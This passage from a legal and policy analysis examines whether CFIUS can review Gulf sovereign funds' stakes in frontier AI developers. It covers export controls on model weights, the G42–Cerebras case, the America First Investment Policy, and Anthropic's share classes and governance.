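Critical infrastructure is a less likely ground for reviewing an investment in an AI company. Treasury's examples are physical and network systems, such as pipelines, ports and internet exchange points, and none is an AI model.

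That leaves critical technology, on which the definition of technical information depends. If a developer is a TID US business only because of its users' data, an unpublished training method is not "necessary to design" any critical technology. On a literal reading, the developer could show the method to a foreign shareholder without creating a covered investment. Whether the models are critical technology therefore matters even if the company qualifies as a TID US business for another reason.

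### Whether the models are critical technology

eCFR's *Critical technologies* defines the term by reference to other laws. The definition covers weapons, nuclear items, dangerous biological agents and many of the goods and technologies on the Commerce Department's export-control list. It also covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It does not name artificial intelligence as a category, so a model counts only if it is subject to an export control on grounds the definition covers.

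In January 2025 Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most advanced AI models to the export-control list, as the law firm Akin explains in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026. Commerce formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

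GIC, QIA and MGX bought into Anthropic's private rounds during that period. Being on the list does not by itself make an item a critical technology, because the definition covers only items that Commerce controls for certain reasons, such as an international agreement or regional stability. If the control on weights met that condition, Anthropic was a critical-technology company in all three rounds. A cautious lawyer would have had good reason to keep observer seats and technical access out of the funds' contracts, regardless of what the administration chose to enforce.

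#### The June 2026 letter

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce based the letter on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One concerns the risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence, and is not part of the CFIUS definition of critical technology. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. Section 4817 codifies section 1758, so if the order was valid on that ground, the two models became critical technology on the day Anthropic received it.

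There are serious doubts about that condition. This was the first time Commerce had used the power, according to an export-control expert cited by the Miami Herald. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

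Another difficulty, according to Mayer Brown, is that customers use these models remotely and never receive the weights, and Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. An Anthropic customer has sued over the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, however, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

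The control ended before a court settled the question. Commerce loosened it for some users of Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew it completely on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that "a license is no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The Diffusion Rule is also gone, so neither control now makes a frontier model critical technology.

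Even a valid order would not have affected the known stakes in Anthropic. Section 800.303(c) exempts deals that were completed or binding before Commerce controlled the technology under section 1758. The order came between the Series H round and the IPO. The exemption would also protect a fund that had negotiated access to technical information before an order, but not any new rights it negotiated afterwards.

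Chips may be a more durable basis for treating an AI developer as a critical-technology company. The November rule that ended the Diffusion Rule also restored licence requirements for exporting advanced chips and related technology to several groups of countries, and added Singapore by name, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer that designs its own advanced chips could therefore qualify whatever the status of its models. The protected information would then be what someone needs to make the chips, and much of what the company knows about training models would still fall outside the definition.

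### When the parties must file

Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. Companies file because CFIUS can review an unfiled deal years later, whereas a cleared deal is safe from further review, with limited exceptions. Filing is mandatory in two situations, and the parties must then file at least 30 days before the deal closes. Missing the deadline can cost them up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Latham & Watkins.

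A filing is mandatory when a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of the votes in an investor and that investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID US business. Most sovereign funds would meet the 49 percent condition, but no known stake in a frontier developer is close to 25 percent. A quarter of Anthropic was worth about $275 billion at the IPO price, nearly half of QIA's total assets.

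The critical-technology trigger has no minimum size. The current text of eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* requires the parties to file if the company makes or develops a critical technology that it would need US permission to export to the investor. They must treat the investor as the technology's end user, even if no export is planned, and ignore most exceptions to the licensing rules. The same test applies to anyone with a large enough stake in the investor, which Latham & Watkins puts at 25 percent of the votes.

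Both triggers apply only to deals that already meet the control or covered-investment test. A fund with a purely passive stake in a weapons maker does not have to file. So if Commerce declared every frontier model a critical technology, passive holders would still be exempt, but a new observer seat for a Gulf fund would probably require a filing.

Investors cannot easily get an official answer in advance about whether CFIUS can review a stake. CFIUS opened an online portal for questions in 2026, but the portal does not provide rulings on whether a deal is reviewable or a filing is mandatory, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal*. If a fund and a developer decide between themselves that a stake is passive, they may never learn whether CFIUS agrees.

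### Staged deals and later purchases

The funds in Anthropic and OpenAI bought shares in successive funding rounds. Under section 800.213, whether an existing investor needs a new CFIUS review depends on whether it gains new rights. An investor that buys 10 percent with no special rights and is later allowed to appoint a director enters a covered transaction at that point, even though it has bought no more shares. If CFIUS has already cleared an investor's 4 percent stake and observer seat, buying another 5 percent with no new rights is not a covered investment.

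MGX's repeated purchases of OpenAI shares could therefore fall outside CFIUS's power if none came with a listed right. A single side letter granting a board observer seat would bring a purchase within that power. If the fund first gained control in a deal that CFIUS cleared, it could keep buying without another review, but nothing suggests that any of these funds has gained control that way.

Investors used to handle the 30-day deadline by splitting a deal in two. The fund paid immediately for shares without special rights, under a contract that gave it a board seat once CFIUS approved. The company got its cash quickly, and the parties filed before the seat took effect.

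Treasury cast doubt on this practice in May 2023, when it stated in guidance that a deal's completion date is the day the investor acquires any of the shares, even if its rights come later (quoted in Covington, 2023). If a foreign company buys 25 percent on 1 July but can't exercise control until CFIUS approves, a mandatory filing is due by 1 June.

Covington argues that the guidance contradicts Treasury's own 2020 commentary, which tied the deadline to the transfer or change in rights "that constitutes a covered transaction". In its example, a foreign investor buys 4.9 percent of a critical-technology company with no special rights, and agrees to buy another 4.9 percent, with a board seat, if the company meets its targets and CFIUS approves. The company misses the targets, so the investor never gets the seat. Under the guidance, the parties apparently still had to file before the first purchase.

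It is also unclear what happens if the investor negotiates the second purchase separately, two years later. The economic result is the same, but the first deal did not mention a board seat. The safest course for a sovereign fund is to leave out of its first contract any future right that would trigger a mandatory filing, unless the parties file before the fund pays.

### A 3 percent stake, worked through

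Suppose a Gulf state's fund buys 3 percent of a frontier developer's votes and has no other stake. The developer is a TID US business because of its users' personal data. The table shows the result for four versions of the contract, each of which adds at most one right to the shares. The last column shows the result if Commerce has also made the developer's models a critical technology and requires a licence to export them to the fund's country.

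| What the fund gets | Models are not critical technology | Models are critical technology |
|---|---|---|
| Shares only | Not reviewable | Not reviewable |
| An observer seat | Covered investment, voluntary filing | Covered investment, compulsory filing |
| Technical briefings on training methods | Probably not reviewable | Covered investment, compulsory filing |
| A veto over major partnerships | Probably control, voluntary filing | Probably control, compulsory filing |

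If the fund holds only shares, it can vote them, sell them and receive the company's financial accounts. This arrangement best fits the public description of the Gulf stakes, and CFIUS cannot review it even if it distrusts the fund. CFIUS could, however, investigate a suspicion that the parties had hidden other terms or designed the deal to evade review.

The observer seat is the clearest case because it makes the investment reviewable whatever the observer hears. The briefings leave a gap because no current export control makes knowledge of how the developer trains its models technical information in CFIUS's sense. A fund could therefore gain that knowledge, which governments most fear losing, and remain outside the test. CFIUS might interpret the term more broadly to prevent this, and a careful developer would refuse the briefings anyway. But a side letter that borrows CFIUS's definition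 would have the same gap unless it also named model weights, training methods and unreleased research.

The fund's veto over partnerships moves the case from the covered-investment test to the control test. The control test lists signing significant contracts as an important matter, and Treasury treated a 7 percent holder that could terminate such contracts as having control. For a developer that depends on cloud and chip companies, partnerships are among its most significant contracts. A narrower veto, for instance over joint marketing deals in the Gulf, might not amount to control. It would still give the fund a part in a substantive decision, but CFIUS could review that only if the deals concerned personal data, critical technology or listed infrastructure.

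Now suppose that the fund has no veto, but the developer's chief executive phones the fund's chair for advice before signing a large partnership. Giving advice can count as involvement, and the rule covers an "ability" to participate as well as a right. But the partnership would have to concern one of those three subjects, and CFIUS would have to show that the investment gave the fund its role. That would be hard to prove from a phone call, because the company might be consulting the fund in the hope of raising more money from it.

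## How the US government has treated Gulf investments in AI

The best-documented test of these rules on a Gulf investor is G42's 2024 agreement to buy shares in Cerebras Systems, a Californian maker of AI chips. G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. It is not a sovereign fund, but it helped found MGX. G42 and Cerebras notified CFIUS of the deal, then replaced the voting shares with non-voting ones and argued that CFIUS had no power over it. Cerebras had to describe the deal publicly because it was preparing to list on a stock exchange, so outsiders know much more about it than about the Gulf funds' contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI.

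### What G42 agreed to buy

Cerebras set out the original terms in a draft prospectus. In May 2024 a G42 fund agreed to buy 22.9 million preferred shares at $14.66 each, or $335 million in total, if regulators approved. That was about half the $27.74 a share that investors had paid in the company's 2021 round, although an existing shareholder agreed to buy at the same price as G42. The draft provided for one class of common stock with one vote per share, so G42 would have become a voting shareholder once Cerebras listed.

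The agreement also gave G42 an option to buy more Cerebras shares if it placed a single order for more than $500 million of Cerebras's products. G42 could buy the shares at 17.5 percent below their recent price, spending up to a tenth of the order's value. After a $1 billion order, for example, G42 could have paid $100 million for shares worth about $121 million.

G42 was already Cerebras's largest customer. It supplied 83 percent of the company's revenue in 2023 and 87 percent (about $119 million of $136 million) in the first half of 2024, according to the risk factors section of Cerebras's later public prospectus.

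Cerebras needs an American licence to export its systems to the UAE, so it probably counts as a critical-technology company under CFIUS's rules. The parties to a deal with such a company must notify CFIUS if the foreign investor is getting control, a board or observer seat, or access to technical information. Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS voluntarily, according to NBC Miami, which cites the prospectus. They presumably believed that G42 was getting none of those rights, and that its votes were the main thing CFIUS might object to.

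### The switch to non-voting shares

The companies then amended their notice to say that G42 would buy non-voting shares, which they argued should not be subject to CFIUS review, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025). In September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice.

CFIUS was still considering the request six months later. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) reported on 25 March that the listing was still waiting for the review to finish. On 31 March, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

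Giving up votes made it less likely that G42 would have control, but G42 could still have met the covered-investment test if it had board access, access to technical information or a part in decisions. The companies' argument that the deal was beyond CFIUS's reach therefore held only if G42 had none of these. It is not clear why CFIUS took so long, but it may have wanted to check whether G42 did.

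CFIUS may also have wanted to know whether the shares would stay non-voting. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says each non-voting Class N share can be converted into one voting Class A share. If G42 could have converted its shares at will, its position would have resembled Treasury's example of a buyer that promises not to vote for ten years, whose purchase CFIUS can still review. Conversion would be largely unconcerning if it could happen only after G42 sold the shares to someone else.

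It is also unclear what CFIUS decided. Reuters later described the outcome as clearance, while EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* reported that the non-voting shares had made clearance unnecessary. Cerebras's phrase fits either account. CFIUS's rules protect a deal from later review if the committee clears it or advises in writing that it lacks jurisdiction. If CFIUS only let the companies withdraw their notice, and they relied on their own legal view, the deal remained open to later review. Cerebras's phrase also doesn't indicate whether CFIUS asked for any conditions.

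### What G42 kept

G42 gave up little besides its voting rights in the amended deal, which had the same number of shares and still included the option that rewarded large orders. G42 could also require Cerebras to register the shares for public sale, which would make them easier to sell.

The companies had agreed that if CFIUS or the President blocked the purchase, they would look for a "suitable economic solution" that would give G42 the same payments as if it had bought the shares. They had not discussed what form this would take and warned that they might never agree on one. Still, the shares themselves mattered little to the financial side of the deal, since a contract could in principle give G42 the same payments without them.

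The switch also did not reduce G42's influence as a customer. A company that gets 87 percent of its revenue from one buyer has strong reason to listen to that buyer, whether or not the buyer can vote. CFIUS reviews investments but not ordinary sales of computers, so it would have had no jurisdiction over this dependence if G42 had never bought a share.

G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell from 85 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks companies' political risks. But Quartr's *Registration filing*, a summary of Cerebras's 2026 prospectus, shows that another Abu Dhabi customer, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, supplied 62 percent in 2025. Together the two accounted for 86 percent, or about $439 million of $510 million, so Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi had not fallen even though its revenue had grown by three-quarters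 in a year.

G42 had apparently stopped being a shareholder in Cerebras by December 2025. Cerebras had withdrawn its first application to go public that October, days after raising $1.1 billion privately, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). When it prepared a new application in December, G42 was missing from the list of investors, and Reuters could not find out why. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) noted that G42 was still the company's biggest customer.

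G42 may never have completed the purchase. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* attributes all of Cerebras's 2025 profit, $237.8 million, to a non-cash restructuring of a liability to G42. A promise to sell shares at a fixed price becomes a larger liability as the shares rise in value, so the profit may have come from cancelling or rewriting a share deal. This is a guess, and other contracts between the companies could explain the profit.

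Cerebras will probably depend less on Abu Dhabi. In January 2026 it announced a deal worth more than $20 billion, several times its total revenue to date, to supply computing to OpenAI.

### The America First Investment Policy

While CFIUS was still considering the Cerebras case, President Trump set out a general policy on foreign investment in the White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025), dated 21 February. He told agencies to keep Chinese investors out of strategic industries and to welcome money from allies and partners, noting that some have "tremendous sovereign wealth funds".

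The America First Investment Policy memorandum encourages "passive investments from all foreign persons". It describes these as non-controlling stakes that carry no voting, board or other governance rights and do not give the investor managerial influence, a part in substantive decisions, or non-public access to technology. In *President Trump Announces America First Investment Policy*, the law firm Crowell & Moring read this as a restatement of existing American support for such investments.

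The President's description of a passive investment differs from CFIUS's rules, however. The rules let a passive investor hold up to 10 percent of the votes, whereas the memorandum seems to allow none. On a strict reading, the Class A shares that MGX bought in Anthropic's IPO would not fit the President's description, even though they could easily pass CFIUS's test. The memorandum also refers to non-public technology in general, so it would cover an AI developer's training methods, which may fall outside CFIUS's definition of technical information.

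Neither difference has direct legal force, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights and CFIUS applies its existing regulations until Treasury changes them. But the memorandum does give lawyers a template that the White House has publicly endorsed, and a cautious developer could copy it into a side letter.

Trump welcomes passive investment from "all foreign persons" in a memorandum that is largely about excluding China. Read literally, that includes a Chinese fund that asks for no rights. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he promises to use every legal tool, including CFIUS, to restrict Chinese-affiliated investment in American technology. Agencies would presumably give priority to the restrictions, but the text does not resolve the conflict.

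For other investors, restrictions are supposed to ease in proportion to their "verifiable distance and independence" from China and other adversaries. G42 had already established some of that distance. To clear a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, it had to cut its close ties to the Chinese company Huawei and sign a security agreement with the United States in 2024, AGBI reports. Even so, CFIUS kept the Cerebras case open well into 2025.

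The President also wants CFIUS to make fewer open-ended agreements with investors. He prefers conditions that a company can complete by a certain date to permanent and expensive compliance duties. Replacing voting shares with non-voting ones is one such condition. A ban on technical briefings fits this approach less well, because the company has to observe it, and somebody has to check that it does, for as long as the fund owns its shares.

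### A faster track for known investors

The memorandum also called for a "fast-track" process for investors from allied and partner countries. Treasury announced a Known Investor Program in May 2025 and began a pilot with a small group of foreign investors that often file with CFIUS. These investors complete a long questionnaire in advance, so officials already have information about them when they file a deal. At the end of July 2026, CFIUS still described the programme as a pilot on its website, and stated that the programme would not change which deals the committee can review.

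Treasury published its proposed entry criteria for the Known Investor Program in February 2026. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), they depend on an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or "Adversary Countries". They do not limit the programme to particular countries. Mondaq's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* lists the questionnaire's five parts, which cover the investor's legal structure, its staff and governance, its business, its dealings with the US government, and its verifiable distance from Adversary Countries.

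Investors with large portfolios have difficulty showing that they keep their distance from China. A sovereign fund may own Chinese shares, invest beside Chinese partners and manage money for outsiders, as MGX does. Even a company from a friendly country can have a Chinese owner. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a case in which one German company tried to buy another that had operations in the United States. CFIUS raised concerns because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer.

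The programme offers little to a purely passive investor because it speeds up CFIUS's review of filed deals, and a stake with no reviewable rights does not need to be filed. Such an investor might also find it harder to join, because a fund that had structured every purchase to stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction would have no record with the committee. A Gulf fund that may later want a board seat at an AI company might therefore benefit from starting to file some of its smaller deals now.

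Investors still have a good reason to stay outside CFIUS review. *A New Paradigm for CFIUS* (2025), by the law firm O'Melveny, argues that politics has increasingly shaped the committee's decisions under both parties. Its main example is the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which President Biden blocked in January 2025 and President Trump allowed five months later. In return, the companies promised $11 billion of investment and gave the US government a "golden share" with power to veto some decisions. Courts cannot review the merits of such decisions by the president. O'Melveny now advises clients to ask whether the investor's home country is negotiating a trade deal with Washington, since officials could use the review as leverage. A Gulf fund would have particular reason to avoid a review if its government is also seeking American chips.

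### Whether CFIUS has examined the frontier stakes

No one has publicly confirmed that CFIUS has examined a sovereign fund's stake in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. That is only weak evidence that no review took place, because federal law bars the government from publishing what companies submit to CFIUS and exempts the material from freedom-of-information requests. The companies may disclose a review, but they rarely have a reason to.

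Cerebras had a reason to disclose its CFIUS review because the investment was unfinished, came from its dominant customer and was holding up its listing. Anthropic's private funding rounds, by contrast, had closed before it listed, and no sovereign fund seems to have owned more than a few percent of it. If CFIUS had quietly looked at one of those stakes and taken no action, Anthropic might reasonably have considered the matter too minor to mention in its prospectus.

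Under a November 2024 rule, CFIUS can also request information about a deal that nobody has filed, so that it can decide whether the deal is within its jurisdiction, as Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) explains. Officials could have sent MGX or OpenAI such a request without either announcing it.

Members of Congress can request a briefing once CFIUS has finished with a deal, but they must keep the companies' information confidential, so the public may learn nothing even if a request succeeds. Lawmakers worried about G42's connections to China, according to NBC Miami. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, welcomed the news in 2024 that G42 was reducing its investments in Chinese companies.

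If CFIUS objects to a completed deal, the investor can be forced to sell. A presidential order required two Chinese companies, both named Suirui, to sell their interests in an American business, Jupiter Systems. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued to enforce the order, in what Dechert describes as the first case of its kind in a federal district court. A sovereign fund that wrongly considered its stake passive would in theory run the same risk, though a government that wants Gulf capital would be much less likely to force a sale.

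### Safe entry or a way round review

The argument for passive terms is that they remove the dangerous parts of an investment and keep the money. An investor without votes, a board seat or technical access has no formal means of steering the company or learning its secrets, whatever its government may want. The rules also let CFIUS focus on deals that do carry such rights. This is the reasoning in Trump's memorandum, and the Cerebras case gives it some support. A company with past ties to Huawei wanted voting shares in Cerebras, an American chipmaker, but gave up the votes because of the prospect of review.

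The argument against is that a sensitive investor can use the same terms to avoid scrutiny. CFIUS officials study an investor's owners, partners and ties to China during a review, and a deal with those terms in its contract is never reviewed. CSIS warns that even investment among allies could give hostile actors indirect access to strategic assets. In *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, Swift and Soh (2026) welcomed the Known Investor Program but urged Treasury to strengthen transparency, eligibility and jurisdictional scope.

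The critics are right that the outcome can depend on the order of events. G42 and Cerebras filed first and made G42's shares non-voting afterwards, so CFIUS already had the case and could take six months to act on their request to withdraw the filing. If they had agreed on non-voting shares from the start, they probably would not have filed, and officials would have had to notice the deal themselves and ask about it.

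A wider jurisdiction would fix that problem, for instance by requiring every state-backed investor to report its stakes in frontier developers. But it would have changed little at Cerebras, where Abu Dhabi's influence came mostly from buying computers.

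## Non-voting shares and founder-controlled votes

A company can keep an investor from swaying shareholder votes by selling it non-voting shares, as Cerebras planned to do with G42, or by selling it voting shares under a charter that gives someone else a majority of the votes. Anthropic does both. Amazon and Google, its largest outside shareholders, hold non-voting shares, and the founders can outvote investors who bought shares in the IPO.

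### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic describes five classes of common stock in its prospectus. Only Classes A and N have a claim on profits, and the other three are used to allocate voting power.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
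| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers whatever goes to shareholders as a whole, including the election of three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four, although one of those seats needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

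Sitting trustees, not investors, appoint new trustees by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, and each trustee serves a renewable one-year term. A state fund therefore cannot use its shares to gain an indirect say over the board's majority. The trust itself has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so it acts mainly through the directors it picks.

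Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees together to overrule the trust and its independent trustees. A sovereign fund could not join these insiders by buying shares, because Class F belongs to the founders' company and Class E goes only to employees.

### What a 4 percent holding is worth

Suppose a fund owns 4 percent of the Class A shares. Class A has 49.9 percent of the general vote, so the fund has about 2 percent. Even if every other Class A holder backed the fund's candidate for director, the founders could defeat that candidate by 50.1 to 49.9. According to the filing, Class A investors generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

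A stake of that size would cost roughly $32 billion at the IPO price. Excluding the shares held by Amazon, Google and the other buyers in the private sale, there are at most about 9.5 billion Class A shares, and 4% of those is 380 million.

MGX probably has somewhat less. The earlier rough estimate of 2.4 percent of the whole company comes to about 320 million shares. If all of them are Class A, MGX has about 3.4 percent of the class and 1.7 percent of the general vote. If ATIC Third kept the shares it bought in 2024 and they now have votes, adding them would bring Abu Dhabi's total to about 3 percent.

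The founders control more than 50.1 percent of the general vote because they also own Class A shares, about 240 million each. These shares make up about 18 percent of the class and add another 9 percentage points, giving the founders about 59 percent of the vote if they agree. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, which Rijo found among the exhibits.

Many founders lose control as their company sells new shares or as they sell their own. Anthropic's founders would not lose control quickly in either case. The Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent no matter how many new shares the company issues. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, but Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 percent and still keep a say over the controlling vote.

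A small holder's vote could matter more if most of the founders cannot agree how to use the Class F share. That share's votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the result. If they divided 52 to 48 in favour of a proposal, a fund with 4 percent of the class could defeat it by changing sides.

The Class F share also disappears if the number of the seven founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days. The Class A holders would then have the entire general vote, and the fund's share of it would rise from 2 to 4 percent. Class A holders could choose three directors without the founders' consent, but the trust would still choose the majority. The founders' share is therefore a strong barrier for now, but a less certain one over the decades that a fund expects to own its stake.

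### Which class the sovereign funds hold

MGX bought Class A shares in the IPO, but it is less clear what MGX, GIC and QIA received in exchange for the shares they had bought privately.

Anthropic had both voting and non-voting stock before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, explains that holders of "voting preferred" shares elected one director. The term implies that other preferred shares had no vote, so a fund that joined a private round could have bought either kind. ATIC Third's shares came from FTX's non-voting Class B stock, and there is no public account of what they became.

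The available evidence suggests that GIC, MGX and Temasek received Class A shares in their private purchases. The known holders of Class N are Amazon, Google, the other six technology companies in the private sale, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund. None is a sovereign investor. The Series H announcement lists GIC as a co-lead and MGX and Temasek among the significant investors. It lists "strategic" infrastructure partners separately, and that group matches the prospectus's description of the Class N holders.

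That is still an inference, since the description allows for exceptions.

Holding only Class N shares would make little practical difference at this company, because a fund would give up only 1 or 2 percent of the votes and the founders can decide the outcome themselves. The legal effect would be larger, since a holder with no votes would come closer to the White House's stricter description of a passive investment. To hold no votes, MGX would have to sign them away by contract, because the Class A shares it bought in the IPO are not convertible.

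Class N shares generally convert to Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. This makes them safer than the ten-year promise not to vote in Treasury's example, because a Class N holder would have to give up its shares before anyone could vote them. However, the prospectus's cover says only "generally," which leaves room for exceptions.

The rule also allows one state to sell non-voting shares to another and have them become voting shares. If MGX held Class N shares and sold them to QIA, QIA would presumably count as unaffiliated and receive voting stock. A sale from MGX to another Abu Dhabi company would be harder to classify, since the same government may back both.

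Conversion slightly dilutes the voting power of existing Class A holders. If Amazon sold all of its 1.94 billion shares to outside investors, the fund's 380 million shares would fall from 4 percent of the class to 3.3 percent, and from 2 percent of the general vote to 1.7 percent. The founders' share would still carry 50.1 percent of the general vote.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX has a more familiar design, with one class of shares that carries one vote each and another that carries ten. Both classes have economic value, so the people in control also have money in the company, whereas Anthropic's founders control the general vote through a share that pays nothing.

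If Class B shares carry ten votes each and Class A shares carry one, the Class B holders have a majority of the votes as long as they own more than one-eleventh of all the stock, or about 9.1 percent. A Class A investor's voting power depends on how many Class B shares there are. If Class B shares made up 40 percent of the stock, for example, a Class A investor with 1 percent of the stock would have 1/(60 + 400), or about 0.2 percent, of the votes.

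SpaceX's prospectus describes a separate right for Class B shareholders to elect most of the directors. They would keep this right even if SpaceX issued so many new shares that Class B lost its majority of the combined votes. Elon Musk chooses most of the directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and he also chooses the rest while he holds most of the combined votes.

A Gulf fund that exchanged its xAI stake for SpaceX shares cannot decide anything with its votes alone, much like an investor in Anthropic. But a state that wanted a favour from SpaceX would need to persuade only Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and accept a board majority that a trust elects.

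Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace all the directors of OpenAI Group, the business in which investors own shares. The Foundation owned about a quarter of the business at the time, but its power over the board comes from special rights that do not depend on owning a majority. Buying more shares therefore does not bring MGX closer to choosing a director, unless it negotiates a separate right.

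OpenAI's history also shows that investors without such votes can sometimes get their way. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, although they had exclusive legal authority over the decision and the investors had no vote with which to replace them. The investors' influence is hard to separate from that of the employees, whose threat to leave could have emptied the company.

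### What a holder keeps without the general vote

A shareholder that cannot win or take part in the general vote still has some legal rights. Their usefulness depends on the size of its stake and on who else owns the same class of shares.

#### Votes by class

Delaware law gives holders of a class of shares, even a non-voting class, a separate vote on charter amendments that would adversely change the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights". An amendment that stopped Class N shares from converting on sale would probably require this vote, because conversion is a feature of that class.

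Delaware's courts interpret non-voting shareholders' right to a class vote narrowly. In 2024 the state's supreme court ruled against non-voting shareholders of Snap and Fox, which had amended their charters to protect senior officers from some damages claims. The shareholders argued that losing the ability to bring those claims entitled them to a class vote. The court disagreed because the ability to sue belonged to shareholders generally and was not a special right of the non-voting class.

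A sovereign fund with 4 percent of Class A would have 4 percent of the vote in a Class A vote but only 2 percent in a general vote, because the founders' Class F share counts only in the general vote. The founders would still hold about 18 percent of the Class A vote through their ordinary shares. A fund with Class N shares would be in a weaker position because Amazon and Google own most of the known shares in that class.

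A merger between Anthropic and another company does not by itself give Class N holders a class vote. A shareholder that objects to a merger, even one with non-voting shares, can sometimes ask a Delaware court to determine the fair value of its shares and order payment in cash. This remedy protects the price the shareholder receives but cannot stop the merger.

#### Vetoes in contracts

An investor can negotiate a contract that requires its consent to certain decisions. Anthropic's private investors once shared a version of this power. According to loops, earlier charters required some decisions, listed in an unpublished agreement, to be approved by either 61 percent of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders.

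On a seven-member board, a 61 percent majority requires five directors. The trust's four appointees would have needed one more vote, from either the preferred shareholders' director or another colleague. But a fund with 4 percent of the voting preferred shares had only 4 percent of the vote for that one seat, and could not give instructions to the director who held it.

By October 2026 the charter had dropped the 61 percent rule. The preferred shareholders' director kept one power, which was to approve some share issues that would otherwise trigger protection against dilution. The listing also ended that separate seat, and shareholders now use the general vote to elect all the directors whom the trust does not.

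Private contracts can give shareholders influence that their shares do not. Anthropic's suppliers have rights over when it can draw their financing, which delivery milestones release money, and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. No known contract gives a sovereign fund a comparable right.

#### Lawsuits over the public benefit

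Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares can sue over that balance. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough.

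The ownership test for bringing a case counts all outstanding shares, so Class N shares qualify as well as Class A. Before Anthropic's IPO, GIC's stake of about 1 percent would have been too small for it to bring a case alone. At $83 a share, any investor now needs only about 24,000 shares. The listing made the right to bring a case much easier to use, but it ended some of the private investors' contractual rights.

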